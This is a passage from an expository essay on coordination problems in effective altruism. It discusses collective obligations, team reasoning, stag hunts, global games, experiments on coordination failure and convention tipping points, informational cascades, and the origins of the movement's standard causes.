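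Dietz thinks the two donors clearly ought to fund the campaign. Since neither has failed to do the most good they could individually, he takes this to be an obligation they have as a group. He concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken, because it needs to recognise collective obligations as well as individual ones. The two kinds of obligation cannot conflict in such cases, for a reason Regan gave. If one member could improve on the group's best outcome by acting differently, the group would have had a better combination of actions available, so that outcome would not have been its best.

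Some philosophers, including Holly Lawford-Smith, hold that a group can have obligations only if it is organised enough to act as an agent. Dietz replies that effective altruist organisations probably meet this standard, and that the wider community, with its shared values and conferences, might meet a looser one.

He is less sure that the movement has missed such an opportunity. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, had donated about $25 million. They could have spent that money on the British referendum or the American presidential election of 2016, but he doubts it would have changed either result. Hillary Clinton lost even though her campaign spent about $370 million more than Donald Trump's.

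### Berkey's dilemma

Dietz was responding to a dilemma that Berkey (2018) posed for critics of effective altruism in *The institutional critique of effective altruism*. If a person's efforts would help bring about a valuable reform, effective altruism already recommends making them. If the reform will fail for lack of support whatever that person does, it is unreasonable to ask them to fund it when their money could meet urgent needs elsewhere.

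This is a good argument about what one person should do when the others have already decided, but it is less satisfying when they are still deciding. Dietz's two donors may then be like the ten researchers who each stay out only because they expect the others to stay out. The advice from the dilemma is correct for both donors, but it doesn't help them out of this position.

Berkey (2019) gives a partial answer in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He argues that theories like Regan's can already require effective altruists to be ready to cooperate and pool their resources, so the movement doesn't need to decide whether groups have obligations of their own. He also points out that other critics, unlike Dietz, seem to think effective altruism is wrong about what individuals should do. Leiter is one of them, since he rejects marginal calculation itself.

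### Collectivism and coordination

In a talk at an effective altruism conference, Greaves distinguishes two ideas that critics tend to confuse. She rejects what she calls collectivism, the view that people must ask what a group can achieve because anyone who asks only about their own effect will see no reason to work for political change. But she accepts the need for coordination, which means counting joint planning with others among an individual's options.

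The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied to Srinivasan, "I am neither a community nor a state", and said that he could decide only what he himself would do. Greaves has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it concedes too much, because McMahan does not challenge the claim that an individual's contribution to political change makes no difference.

Greaves replies with the averaging argument about chickens. Suppose a supermarket orders another 25 chickens each time it sells 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many other people will buy one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is the death of one chicken. Greaves admits an exception of the kind Budolfson's T-shirt example illustrates. If 579 people buy chickens and all know it, no shopper makes any difference, although together they cause 575 deaths. She thinks political campaigns are rarely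 like this. The quarter of a million people who joined the March on Washington in 1963 could not have known exactly how many would come, or how the march's success depended on the number.

The ten researchers showed that this kind of averaging fails when people have good evidence that participation will be nowhere near the threshold. But it handles Dietz's example well. If the campaign would lift a million people out of poverty, a donor should support it as long as the chance that the other donor will do the same is more than about one in a million. Both donors would mistakenly choose GiveDirectly only if each were almost certain that the other would choose it.

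The averaging helps Whiff and Poof less. If Whiff must decide without knowing what Poof will do, pushing has the higher expected value only if there is more than a three in eight chance that Poof will push. If each thinks the other has a one in four chance of pushing, neither pushes, even though both have correctly calculated the expected value of their own act. A large enough payoff can make up for low confidence that others will cooperate, but when the alternative is worth more than half as much, as it is here, people need substantial confidence in each other.

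### The lake

Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, defends individual reasoning with a different example. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and a community is building a fence to keep others out. A volunteer can help build it or work as a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman stipulates that one more builder will make no difference, because the project will have either enough builders without this volunteer or too few even with the volunteer's help. The volunteer should clearly be a lifeguard, even if the fence will save more children than any lifeguard could.

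Freiman uses this to answer Leiter. It would be bad if everyone chose to be a lifeguard. It would also be bad if everyone became a neurosurgeon and nobody farmed, but that is no objection to becoming a neurosurgeon. He argues that joining an anti-capitalist revolution is pointless while it has few supporters, and will probably still be pointless if it gains many, because it can succeed without everyone joining.

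These are the positions that McBride called "lost cause" and "redundant". The lake example rules out the pivotal position by stipulation, but most of the difficulty is in judging how likely that position is. Suppose the fence would save 300 more children and a lifeguard would save three. A volunteer with more than a 1% chance of determining whether the fence gets built should help to build it. Freiman could agree, since he accepts that political work is sometimes the best thing an individual can do. But he thinks critics still have to show that it is likely to do more good. He points out that GiveWell expects $2 billion in donations to save over 200,000 lives, and that nobody has produced comparable evidence for revolutionary politics. This is a strong point against Leiter's proposal, but it matters little for modest reforms whose supporters can estimate how many people they need.

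### Reasoning as a member of a team

Dietz recognises that a collective obligation changes nothing unless individuals act on it. He suggests that they use team reasoning, developed by Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach. Ordinarily, Whiff would ask what to do given what Poof is likely to do. But what Poof is likely to do depends on what Poof expects Whiff to do, so the reasoning can become circular. A team reasoner instead asks what the two of them should do, sees that the best combination is for both to push, and pushes because that is their part of the combination.

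Freiman objects that this doesn't give the donors in Dietz's example the assurance they need. A donor who supports the campaign alone helps nobody, so supporting it without assurance that the other donor will too would be reckless. A donor who has that assurance can see without team reasoning that supporting the campaign does the most good. Broi reports a similar argument from Browne, who holds that the conditions that make team reasoning appropriate also make it unnecessary.

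The objection works better for one person than for two. If Whiff knows that Poof is a team reasoner, Whiff can expect Poof to push, and so has ordinary grounds to push too. But that expectation depends on Poof's team reasoning. If both reason individually, and both know it, neither has yet learned anything about what the other will do. Team reasoning can therefore give people assurance when they have no other source of it, provided they have reason to think that others reason the same way.

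Broi mentions evidential decision theory as another possible source of an individual reason to push. According to this theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world. If Whiff believes that Poof thinks in much the same way, Whiff's decision to push is a sign that Poof will push too, which gives Whiff a reason to do it. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to act, since Whiff's decision has no influence on Poof's.

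How much confidence does team reasoning itself require? Dietz says that team reasoners can be "circumspect", meaning that they take account of whether others are likely to do their part. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have an independent probability w of being a team reasoner, and that anyone who isn't one doesn't push. If team reasoners always push, the expected value for the pair is

10w² + 6(1 − w)²,

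because both push with probability w², neither pushes with probability (1 − w)², and the outcome is otherwise worth nothing. This exceeds the 6 they would get by never pushing only if w is above three quarters. With w at one half, the policy is worth 4, and a careful team reasoner would not adopt it. So team reasoning can pick out the best joint action when nobody knows what the others will do, but it is a poor guide for people who have little idea how the others think.

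Donors, unlike Whiff and Poof, can usually talk to each other. Freiman suggests that an organisation could collect pledges that take effect only if enough people make them. Broi doubts that Dietz's problem often arises in effective altruism, because its members have many opportunities to communicate. He adds that members still disagree considerably about politics. So two donors may talk at length and fail to cooperate because one doesn't believe the reform would work.

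### Wanting the difference to be one's own

The arguments so far assume that people care only about how good the outcome is. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) consider people who want to do good themselves and are averse to the risk that their own efforts will achieve nothing. They show that such people can end up with a worse result than they could have had, even when they agree about all the facts.

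In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but also does harm, which we can suppose is as bad as losing half a life. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. Together, Rio and Renzo are certain to save four lives if both choose the risky project, but achieve the equivalent of saving three if both choose the safe one.

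The risky project also does more good on average for each person, saving two lives compared with the equivalent of 1.5 for the safe one. But someone who is averse enough to making no difference will choose the safe project. For instance, a person who values their contribution at the square root of the lives they save will value the safe project at about 1.22 and the risky one at 1. If Rio and Renzo both think this way, together they will achieve the equivalent of one life less than if both had chosen the risky projects. Neither wanted to take any risk with the total, and there would have been none if both had chosen the risky projects.

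The paper contrasts this with two friends who both prefer curry to pizza but care more about eating together. Each expects the other to go to the pizza restaurant, so they meet there. A phone call would solve their problem, because once each expects the other to choose curry, neither has a reason to choose pizza. A call wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, because even if Renzo promises to choose the risky project, Rio still faces an even chance of saving nobody and still prefers the safe one. They could both choose the risky projects if they cared about the total, or about the difference they make together.

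Greaves and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to people who maximise expected value and agree about both values and probabilities. Like Tilley's players who share a single goal, these people all rank the possible combinations of choices in the same order. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium, although they may settle on a worse equilibrium, as the two friends did.

The same aversion makes threshold strategies harder to start. When each of the other nine researchers is 30% likely to join the project, joining adds 2.2 expected units, compared with 1 from working alone, but has a 93% chance of adding nothing. A researcher who values their contribution at its square root will value joining at only 0.4 and will keep working alone. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such a preference is always wrong, since people may reasonably want their own lives to be meaningful. But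 they argue that it isn't pure benevolence, and that people who adopt it to do the most good are mistaken.

### Where the two sides agree

In practice, Dietz and his critics agree on a good deal. Dietz accepts that nobody should give to a joint effort that is bound to fail, and Regan's procedure leads to the same conclusion. Greaves and Broi both count contacting and organising other people among the things an individual can do to achieve the most good. Freiman goes further and says that if leaders of effective altruist organisations could arrange conditional pledges for a valuable reform and don't, they have failed in their individual obligation. Dietz would say that the group has failed too, but on both views someone should have arranged the pledges.

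They also agree that people need grounds for expecting others to take part, and even an explicit agreement may not be enough. Regan supposes that Whiff and Poof get two chances to push their buttons. Neither pushes the first time, and they then meet and agree to push the second time. The agreement gives each of them a reason to expect the other to push, but the first round gives them a reason to expect the opposite. Regan sees no general reason to think that the agreement will outweigh the first round.

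## How expectations settle a group on one option

Whether Whiff and Poof push their buttons the second time depends on what each now expects of the other. This is an example of what game theorists call equilibrium selection, the problem of predicting and explaining which equilibrium people end up in when a game has several.

### The better outcome and the safer one

In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner has more than a three-quarters chance of doing the same. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two ways to compare equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if everyone is better off in it, as both hunters are when they hunt stag. Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by switching when the partner does not. A hunter who switches to hare while the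 partner hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who switches to stag while the partner hunts hare gets nothing instead of 3, a loss of 3. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Here the product is 9 for hare and 1 for stag, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. When both players face the same choices and payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either option.

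The safer option can therefore win even though everyone prefers the riskier one. It is enough for each hunter to suspect that the other will be cautious, even if neither doubts that the other would like a stag.

When two people face a symmetric choice between two options and care only about their total payoff, the better equilibrium is always also risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to pick either option. This holds because a mismatch gives the same total whichever person chose which option, so only the joint results of matching matter. This is why a shared aim lowers the confidence needed to hunt stag from three quarters to three eighths. The rule does not extend to larger groups. The ten researchers' 8-unit project was worth doing, but someone who thought every number of joiners equally likely would stay out of it.

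Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance, as Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. They thought that if one equilibrium is best for everybody, rational players should be able to settle on it.

### How small doubts can remove the better outcome

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion for games with two players and two options. In their "global games", chance picks the payoffs from a range, and each player privately observes them with a small error.

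An example in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare is easy to restate as a stag hunt. Suppose the value of a hare, h, could be anything from below 0, when catching one isn't worth the trouble, to above 4. Each hunter estimates h privately and may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare whatever the partner does, because even a shared stag is worth only 4.
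2. A hunter whose estimate is 4 knows that the partner's estimate is as likely to be above 4 as below it. The partner therefore hunts hare with a probability of at least one half. Hunting stag is worth at most 2, so this hunter hunts hare too.
3. Hunters with slightly lower estimates can now expect anyone with a higher estimate to hunt hare. For them, too, hunting stag is worth at most 2. The same argument applies at 3.9, at 3.8 and so on, and stops only at 2.
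4. From the other end, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag whatever the partner does. A hunter at 0 then expects at least 2 from hunting stag, and the argument climbs until it also reaches 2.

The only remaining strategy is to hunt hare if your estimate is above 2 and stag if it is below. If a hare is actually worth 3, both estimates fall between 2.9 and 3.1, so both people hunt hare, although each is certain that they would both do better hunting stag together. Smaller errors don't change this, because the cut-off remains at 2, the value at which neither option is risk-dominant.

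The doubts have this effect because they grow as each hunter thinks about what the other knows. A hunter whose estimate is 3 knows that h is at most 3.1. The partner's estimate could be as high as 3.2, so the hunter can be sure only that the partner knows h is at most 3.3. One step further, the limit on what the hunter can be sure the partner knows the hunter knows is 3.5. After five such steps the limit is 4.1, and at that step neither can rule out that a hare is worth more than a stag.

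*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports that later theorists extended the result to many players and many options, and it describes the experimental support for the result as strong. The extension requires each person to have more reason to choose an option as more people choose it. The ten researchers' project doesn't meet this condition, since a seventh recruit adds nothing. The result also needs extreme cases to start from. If everyone knew that a hare could never be worth more than a stag, the first step would not apply, and it would still be an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag.

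### Why private agreement is not enough

A fact is common knowledge, in the strict sense, if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can all agree with a plan without their agreement being common knowledge.

Suppose a stag hunt with the same payoffs needs ten hunters, and one of them emails a plan to the rest. Each recipient has a 90% chance of reading it in time. A hunter who has read the plan and likes it must still consider whether the other nine know about it. The sender does, but the chance that the other eight recipients have all read it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, well below the 75% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. The hunter therefore goes after a hare, even if everyone has in fact read the email. If the sender announces the same plan at a meeting instead, each hunter sees the others hear it and so knows that they know about it.

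With only two hunters, a message that arrives nine times in ten can be enough for them to coordinate on hunting stag, even without perfect common knowledge. A sender who trusts the partner to act on the message expects 3.6 from hunting stag, which is better than a hare.

### Large groups and pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments on this subject. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7, which Crawford interprets as effort on a shared task, and they could not talk to each other. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own number.

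| Your number | Lowest number is 7 | Lowest number is 4 | Lowest number is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best when all choose 7. Yet in all seven large groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1. They evidently understood the game, because when the experimenters made high numbers free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

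Pairs did much better. Twelve of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached 7. When partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend, so part of the pairs' success came from dealing repeatedly with the same person.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. For someone deciding between 7 and 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is above one half. In a pair, that requires more than 50% confidence that the other person will choose 7. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, it requires about 95% confidence in each of the other 14. According to UC San Diego teaching slides, risk dominance predicts behaviour better in large groups, and payoff dominance predicts it better in small groups whose members build reputations with each other.

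### Growing a group that already cooperates

Large organisations do coordinate, and one explanation is that most started small. Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), using a version of the same game that paid 40 cents less per round. In five groups that began with 12 people, the lowest choice fell to 1. Weber also started groups with two people and grew them to 12, almost always adding one person at a time.

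In nine of these growing groups, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew they had seen it. By the time these groups reached 12 members, three still had everyone choosing 7, three had fallen to 1, and three were in between. In three further groups, newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, and the lowest choice was 1 by the time there were eight members. So slow growth helped only when newcomers knew what the group had been doing, and even then it often failed. The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the difference between the informed growing groups and those that began large is only just significant at the 10% level when each session counts as one observation.

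One group came to expect that growth would reduce its lowest choice. That choice had fallen by one as newcomers arrived, and several members began to lower their own numbers in advance. In a related experiment, Weber had four participants act as managers and decide when to add people. All four added people too quickly, and the lowest choice dropped. Two then started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

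Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that raising the reward for coordinating could help groups with a history of failure to coordinate, but that large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had improved, lowering the reward again had little effect. Letting people choose their groups also helps. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), participants could leave groups and merge them, and large, efficient groups prevailed in most of the experimental communities.

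### What makes one option stand out

When payoffs in a game depend on the lowest choice, one cautious person can ruin the result for everyone. Most communities depend less on any one member, so a second experiment may be a better guide to them. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) based payoffs on the median choice instead, mostly using groups of nine. In the main version, participants earned more when the median was high and less the further their own choice was from it. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, each group converged within five or ten rounds on an equilibrium determined by its first median, rather than sliding to the lowest choice. A group that started at 4 stayed there, and each member earned $1.00 per round, although all of them would have earned $1.30 at 7.

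The first median had become what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to notice it and choose it too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon, though neither is an especially good choice for someone who isn't meeting anyone.

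An option's name can help a group settle on it, just as a precedent can. In another version of the median game, every number paid equally well, so participants had only the labels to go on, and they seem to have used them to coordinate. Labels can also be tied to group loyalties. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* describes an experiment around the 2020 American elections in which some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan images. The payoffs were identical, but the groups with partisan images settled on a convention much faster.

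A prominent advocate can make an option stand out even to people who don't trust the advocate's judgment. Crawford quotes John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investment to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Each reader has to guess what the others will guess, so their own taste matters little. If the ten researchers had several equally good projects to choose from, it would make sense for all of them to choose the one a famous colleague had just recommended in public, provided each thought the others had heard the recommendation. The same reasoning could keep them on that project after a better one appeared.

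When people need to do different things, a focal option helps only if something also distinguishes the people. Crawford contrasts drivers meeting head-on, who only have to keep to the same side, with drivers meeting at an intersection, where one must go and the other must stop. A traffic light solves the intersection problem by showing the drivers different colours. Similarly, researchers who agree that six of them should join a project need something like seniority or order of application to decide which six.

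### How many people it takes to change a convention

Once a group has settled on an option, a determined minority may still be able to change the group's choice. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both members typed a name for the face, gaining 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they didn't. Each group soon agreed on a name. Confederates of the experimenters then began using a different name and never gave it up.

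The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

A quarter of a group can be enough to switch everyone to a new name because people judge by a limited number of recent encounters. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, each person uses whichever name was more common in their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a run of 12 encounters will contain seven or more uses of it about once in 70 times, compared with about once in 1,500 times if 15% use it. Each person who switches, even temporarily, makes further switches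 more likely, and above a share of about 24%, switching continues until everyone uses the new name.

That share depends on the setting. In the model, it rises to 40% if people remember 100 encounters and drops below 10% if they value the new convention twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reviews estimates from 3.5% to 40%, while *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as typical but sensitive to social structure and memory. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) models people who meet in groups instead of pairs, and finds that very small minorities can sometimes succeed.

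Campaigners have nevertheless quoted the 25% figure as a target. In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, Özden (2024) objects that people care far more about eating meat or owning a car than about what to call a stranger's photograph. He also points out that the experiment paid people to match, whereas someone who gives up a petrol car or meat often has to pay more. He cites research on reusable cups that put the tipping point at 50–65%.

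*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue than green, but over time members' preferences switched to green one by one. Members who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group were choosing the other colour. This made going first costly, and because there were no confederates, change had to come from ordinary members willing to bear the cost.

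If b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and c is the largest penalty, switching pays in the current round once the share who have already switched exceeds

0.5 − 0.5 × b/c.

With a tipping point of 43%, none of six groups switched to green, even after almost everyone preferred it. With tipping points of 30% or 23%, 11 of 12 groups switched. These tipping points measure something different from Centola and colleagues' 25%, which is the share of people who must be willing to hold out regardless of the consequences. When members could set the penalty themselves, they kept it so high that only one group in six switched.

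Two other remedies worked without changing the payoffs. With the tipping point still at 43%, some groups held a poll on which colour members preferred, and others received public information about preferences in earlier groups. Nine of these 12 groups changed, although *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later VoxEU article, reports ten. Members of the groups that stayed stuck had also known how quickly preferences were shifting. Knowing that most people wanted green was apparently not enough, and members also needed a public reason to expect others to act on that preference. Faster feedback about what others were choosing helped only one group in six, perhaps because it quickly showed people who tried to switch first that nobody was following.

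Differences within a group make tipping less reliable. In the election experiment in *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, researchers gave half of each group strong incentives to abandon the convention. Groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new convention, but partisan labels made the switch unreliable. In an experiment with 1,400 participants, described in a University of Lausanne seminar abstract, some mixtures of preferences sharply limited the effect of small interventions.

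### From cash games to careers and grants

The small stakes don't change the confidence needed to hunt stag for someone who maximises expected earnings, which stays at three quarters even if every payoff is multiplied by a thousand. But people may be more cautious with a career than with a dollar, so larger stakes could make the safe option more attractive. A more cautious hunter, who values payoffs at their square root, needs to be about 87% confident.

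A shared aim, by contrast, makes people more willing to choose a high number. Participants in the lowest-number game earned money for themselves. In a group of 15, someone who cared only about their own earnings would choose 7 over 1 if they saw more than a 50% chance that all the others would choose 7, which requires about 95% confidence in each of them. Someone who cared only about the group's total earnings would need only about a 3% chance, or about 78% confidence in each. The results for large groups therefore probably exaggerate how often committed altruists would fail in the same position, although everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium for them.

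Unlike most of these participants, people in real communities can also talk to each other. Weber notes that communication helps small groups, but large ones still struggle. People choosing careers also face problems that the experiments removed. The students knew exactly what each outcome was worth, while donors and researchers disagree about whether a joint project would succeed. The students could also correct a mistake a minute later, but a researcher who retrains for a field that never attracts enough people may lose years.

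The percentages are a poor guide to how many donors or researchers a new priority needs. The effects of group size and history are more likely to carry over, because they come from the need to predict other people, and people still have to do that when the stakes are larger. A funder who wants to start a joint programme has better reason to begin with a few people who trust each other, and show later recruits what they have done, than to wait until a quarter of the field has joined.

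## How copying, advice and funding create default priorities

The participants in those experiments earned more by matching one another. A group can also converge on one option when nobody gains from matching, because people treat each other's choices as evidence about which option is best. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

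The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out their own, so they fall back on the starting odds and also go to A. They would have chosen A whatever their tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people eat at A, although together they hold overwhelming evidence for B. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that people who join the crowd do to those who choose after them. He suggests that academic researchers who choose a "hot" topic may be influenced in the same way.

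### How a few early choices can settle a question

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model. An informational cascade begins when someone's best option is to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose the members of a community choose one at a time between two research projects. One project is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each member forms a private judgement that is right two times in three. Members can see which projects earlier members chose but not why, and they toss a coin if the evidence seems balanced.

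1. The first member follows their own judgement.
2. If the second member's judgement agrees with the first member's choice, they choose the same project. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two chose the same project, the odds that it is better are 5 to 2. A third member who privately favours the other project still faces odds of 5 to 4 against their own judgement, so they join the first two. Everyone after them does the same.
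4. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third member starts again from the first member's position.

The first two members both choose the better project with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, with the 1/9 coming from coin tosses. They both choose the worse one with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and they split with probability 2/9. Starting again after a split doesn't change the ratio of 5 to 2, so the group eventually settles on the worse project with probability 2/7, or about 29%. A member working alone would be wrong a third of the time, so watching the others helps very little. If 25 members instead pooled their private judgements and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 4% of the time.

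A cascade also starts quickly. The chance that the first ten members avoid one is about 1 in 1,800. After it starts, further choices add no evidence, so a thousand people working on the same project are no better a guide to its merits than the first two were. Someone who judges the evidence by the number of people will be far too confident.

A slightly better-informed leader can make a group's decisions worse. If the first member is right 68% of the time and everyone else 67%, the second member should defer even when they disagree, and so should all the rest. The group then relies on one person's judgement and is wrong 32% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call such people "fashion leaders". They mention that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority,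 which kept junior judges from following senior ones. Stubbornness can also help by keeping members' judgements independent. If all members were equally accurate, and everyone in the second member's position followed their own judgement instead of tossing a coin, the group would be wrong only one time in five.

Two features of real communities weaken cascades. First, people often explain their choices. If later members could see the judgements behind earlier choices, the evidence would keep growing and the group would eventually settle on the better project. 80,000 Hours and GiveWell both publish their reasoning, but a reader who looks only at the resulting rankings still sees only choices. Second, some choices vary by degree. A donor who gives slightly less to a cause than the previous donor reveals a doubt, while someone who takes a full-time job in it usually reveals only that they thought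 it good enough to join. Cascades should therefore be a greater danger with careers than with donations.

### How much people actually copy

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One contained two light balls and one dark ball, and the other contained two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Six students then took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and publicly guessing which urn it came from, earning $2 if they were right. A single draw therefore indicated the correct urn two times in three, as in the example above. Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

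Later work suggests that people copy less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' behaviour much better than correct reasoning about probabilities did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and found that when participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, most did not. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, dispute how he estimated the payoffs.

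If Weizsäcker is roughly right, the third member in the example would usually stick to their own judgement, since the odds against it are only 5 to 4. They would be slightly more likely to be wrong than if they copied, but later members would have more evidence, so the group would do better than the model predicts. But someone new to a field may copy more than the participants in these experiments did, because a newcomer has reason to think that others are better informed and the participants had none.

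Evidence from outside the urn experiments shows that early choices can matter a great deal. A 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes an experiment in which people in several separate online markets could see which songs others in their own market had downloaded. The markets offered the same songs, but their popularity rankings were only weakly correlated, so much of the difference must have come from who happened to choose what first.

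### Why a default can outlast the evidence for it

A cascade is easy to upset. Suppose someone publishes a new judgement, no more reliable than any one member's, against the popular project. The odds in favour of the project fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next member who privately prefers the other project now has good reason to choose it, even if a thousand people have already chosen the popular one. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions change suddenly.

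The priorities of a community are usually harder to change than this, partly because each person who adopts an option makes it more useful to the next. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It shows that chance events can lock an economy into one technology, which may not be the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the railways it connects with use the same one.

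Causes can work the same way if people who join early become mentors and employers for those who come later. Imagine two equally good causes, with half of all newcomers suited to each. A newcomer does 10 units of good in the cause that suits them or 6.5 in the other, plus 1 unit for each person already there. At first, people join the cause that suits them. But once one cause is four people ahead, even a newcomer suited to the smaller cause does half a unit more good in the larger one, so everyone who arrives after that joins the larger cause. If newcomers arrive in random order, one cause gets four people ahead after 16 arrivals on average.

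This lead becomes more secure as it grows, unlike a cascade. Once one cause is 50 people ahead, a newcomer suited to the smaller cause would choose it only with evidence that the smaller cause was worth at least 46.5 more units per person. This result depends on each additional colleague continuing to add value. If colleagues' help could never be worth more than 3 units in total, people suited to the smaller cause would keep choosing it, and both causes would survive. This may be more realistic for a large community, where the hundredth potential mentor adds little.

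Organisations add to the inertia through the people they hire. People who think a strategy is especially important are the most likely to apply for jobs carrying it out, so its staff will tend to overrate it even if the community judges it correctly. Suppose a community values two strategies equally, but each organisation's staff think their own is worth twice as much as the other. One organisation can run a project that advances its own strategy by 10 units and sets the other back by 15. Its staff count the 10 units as 20, see a net gain of 5, and go ahead. If the second organisation runs a similar project for its own strategy, both strategies end up 5 units worse off.

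Donors could object, but they often leave strategy to the organisations they support. People can reduce the problem by giving more weight to other people's estimates when deciding where to work. Leaders can also seek out whoever disagrees with them most and ask what evidence would change either side's mind.

A large funder can have more influence than any of these forces, because its choices determine which jobs exist. Suppose a foundation pays for 60 of a community's 100 jobs and puts all 60 in one cause. A newcomer who counts the people working on each cause will think that 60 people have judged this one the best, when some of them may have taken the jobs available. The newcomer may then train for the same cause because it seems to have wide support and has the most jobs. The foundation may take the large number of good applicants as a sign that it chose well.

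### How effective altruism came to have three standard causes

Effective altruism has three standard causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Many organisations now put existential risk under the broader heading of global catastrophic risk.

Global health came first. GiveWell began in 2007 by comparing charities in several areas, including education in the United States, and soon concluded that health programmes in poor countries did far more good for the money. It could use trials and health statistics to show donors why it recommended one charity over another. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2009, also concentrated on global poverty.

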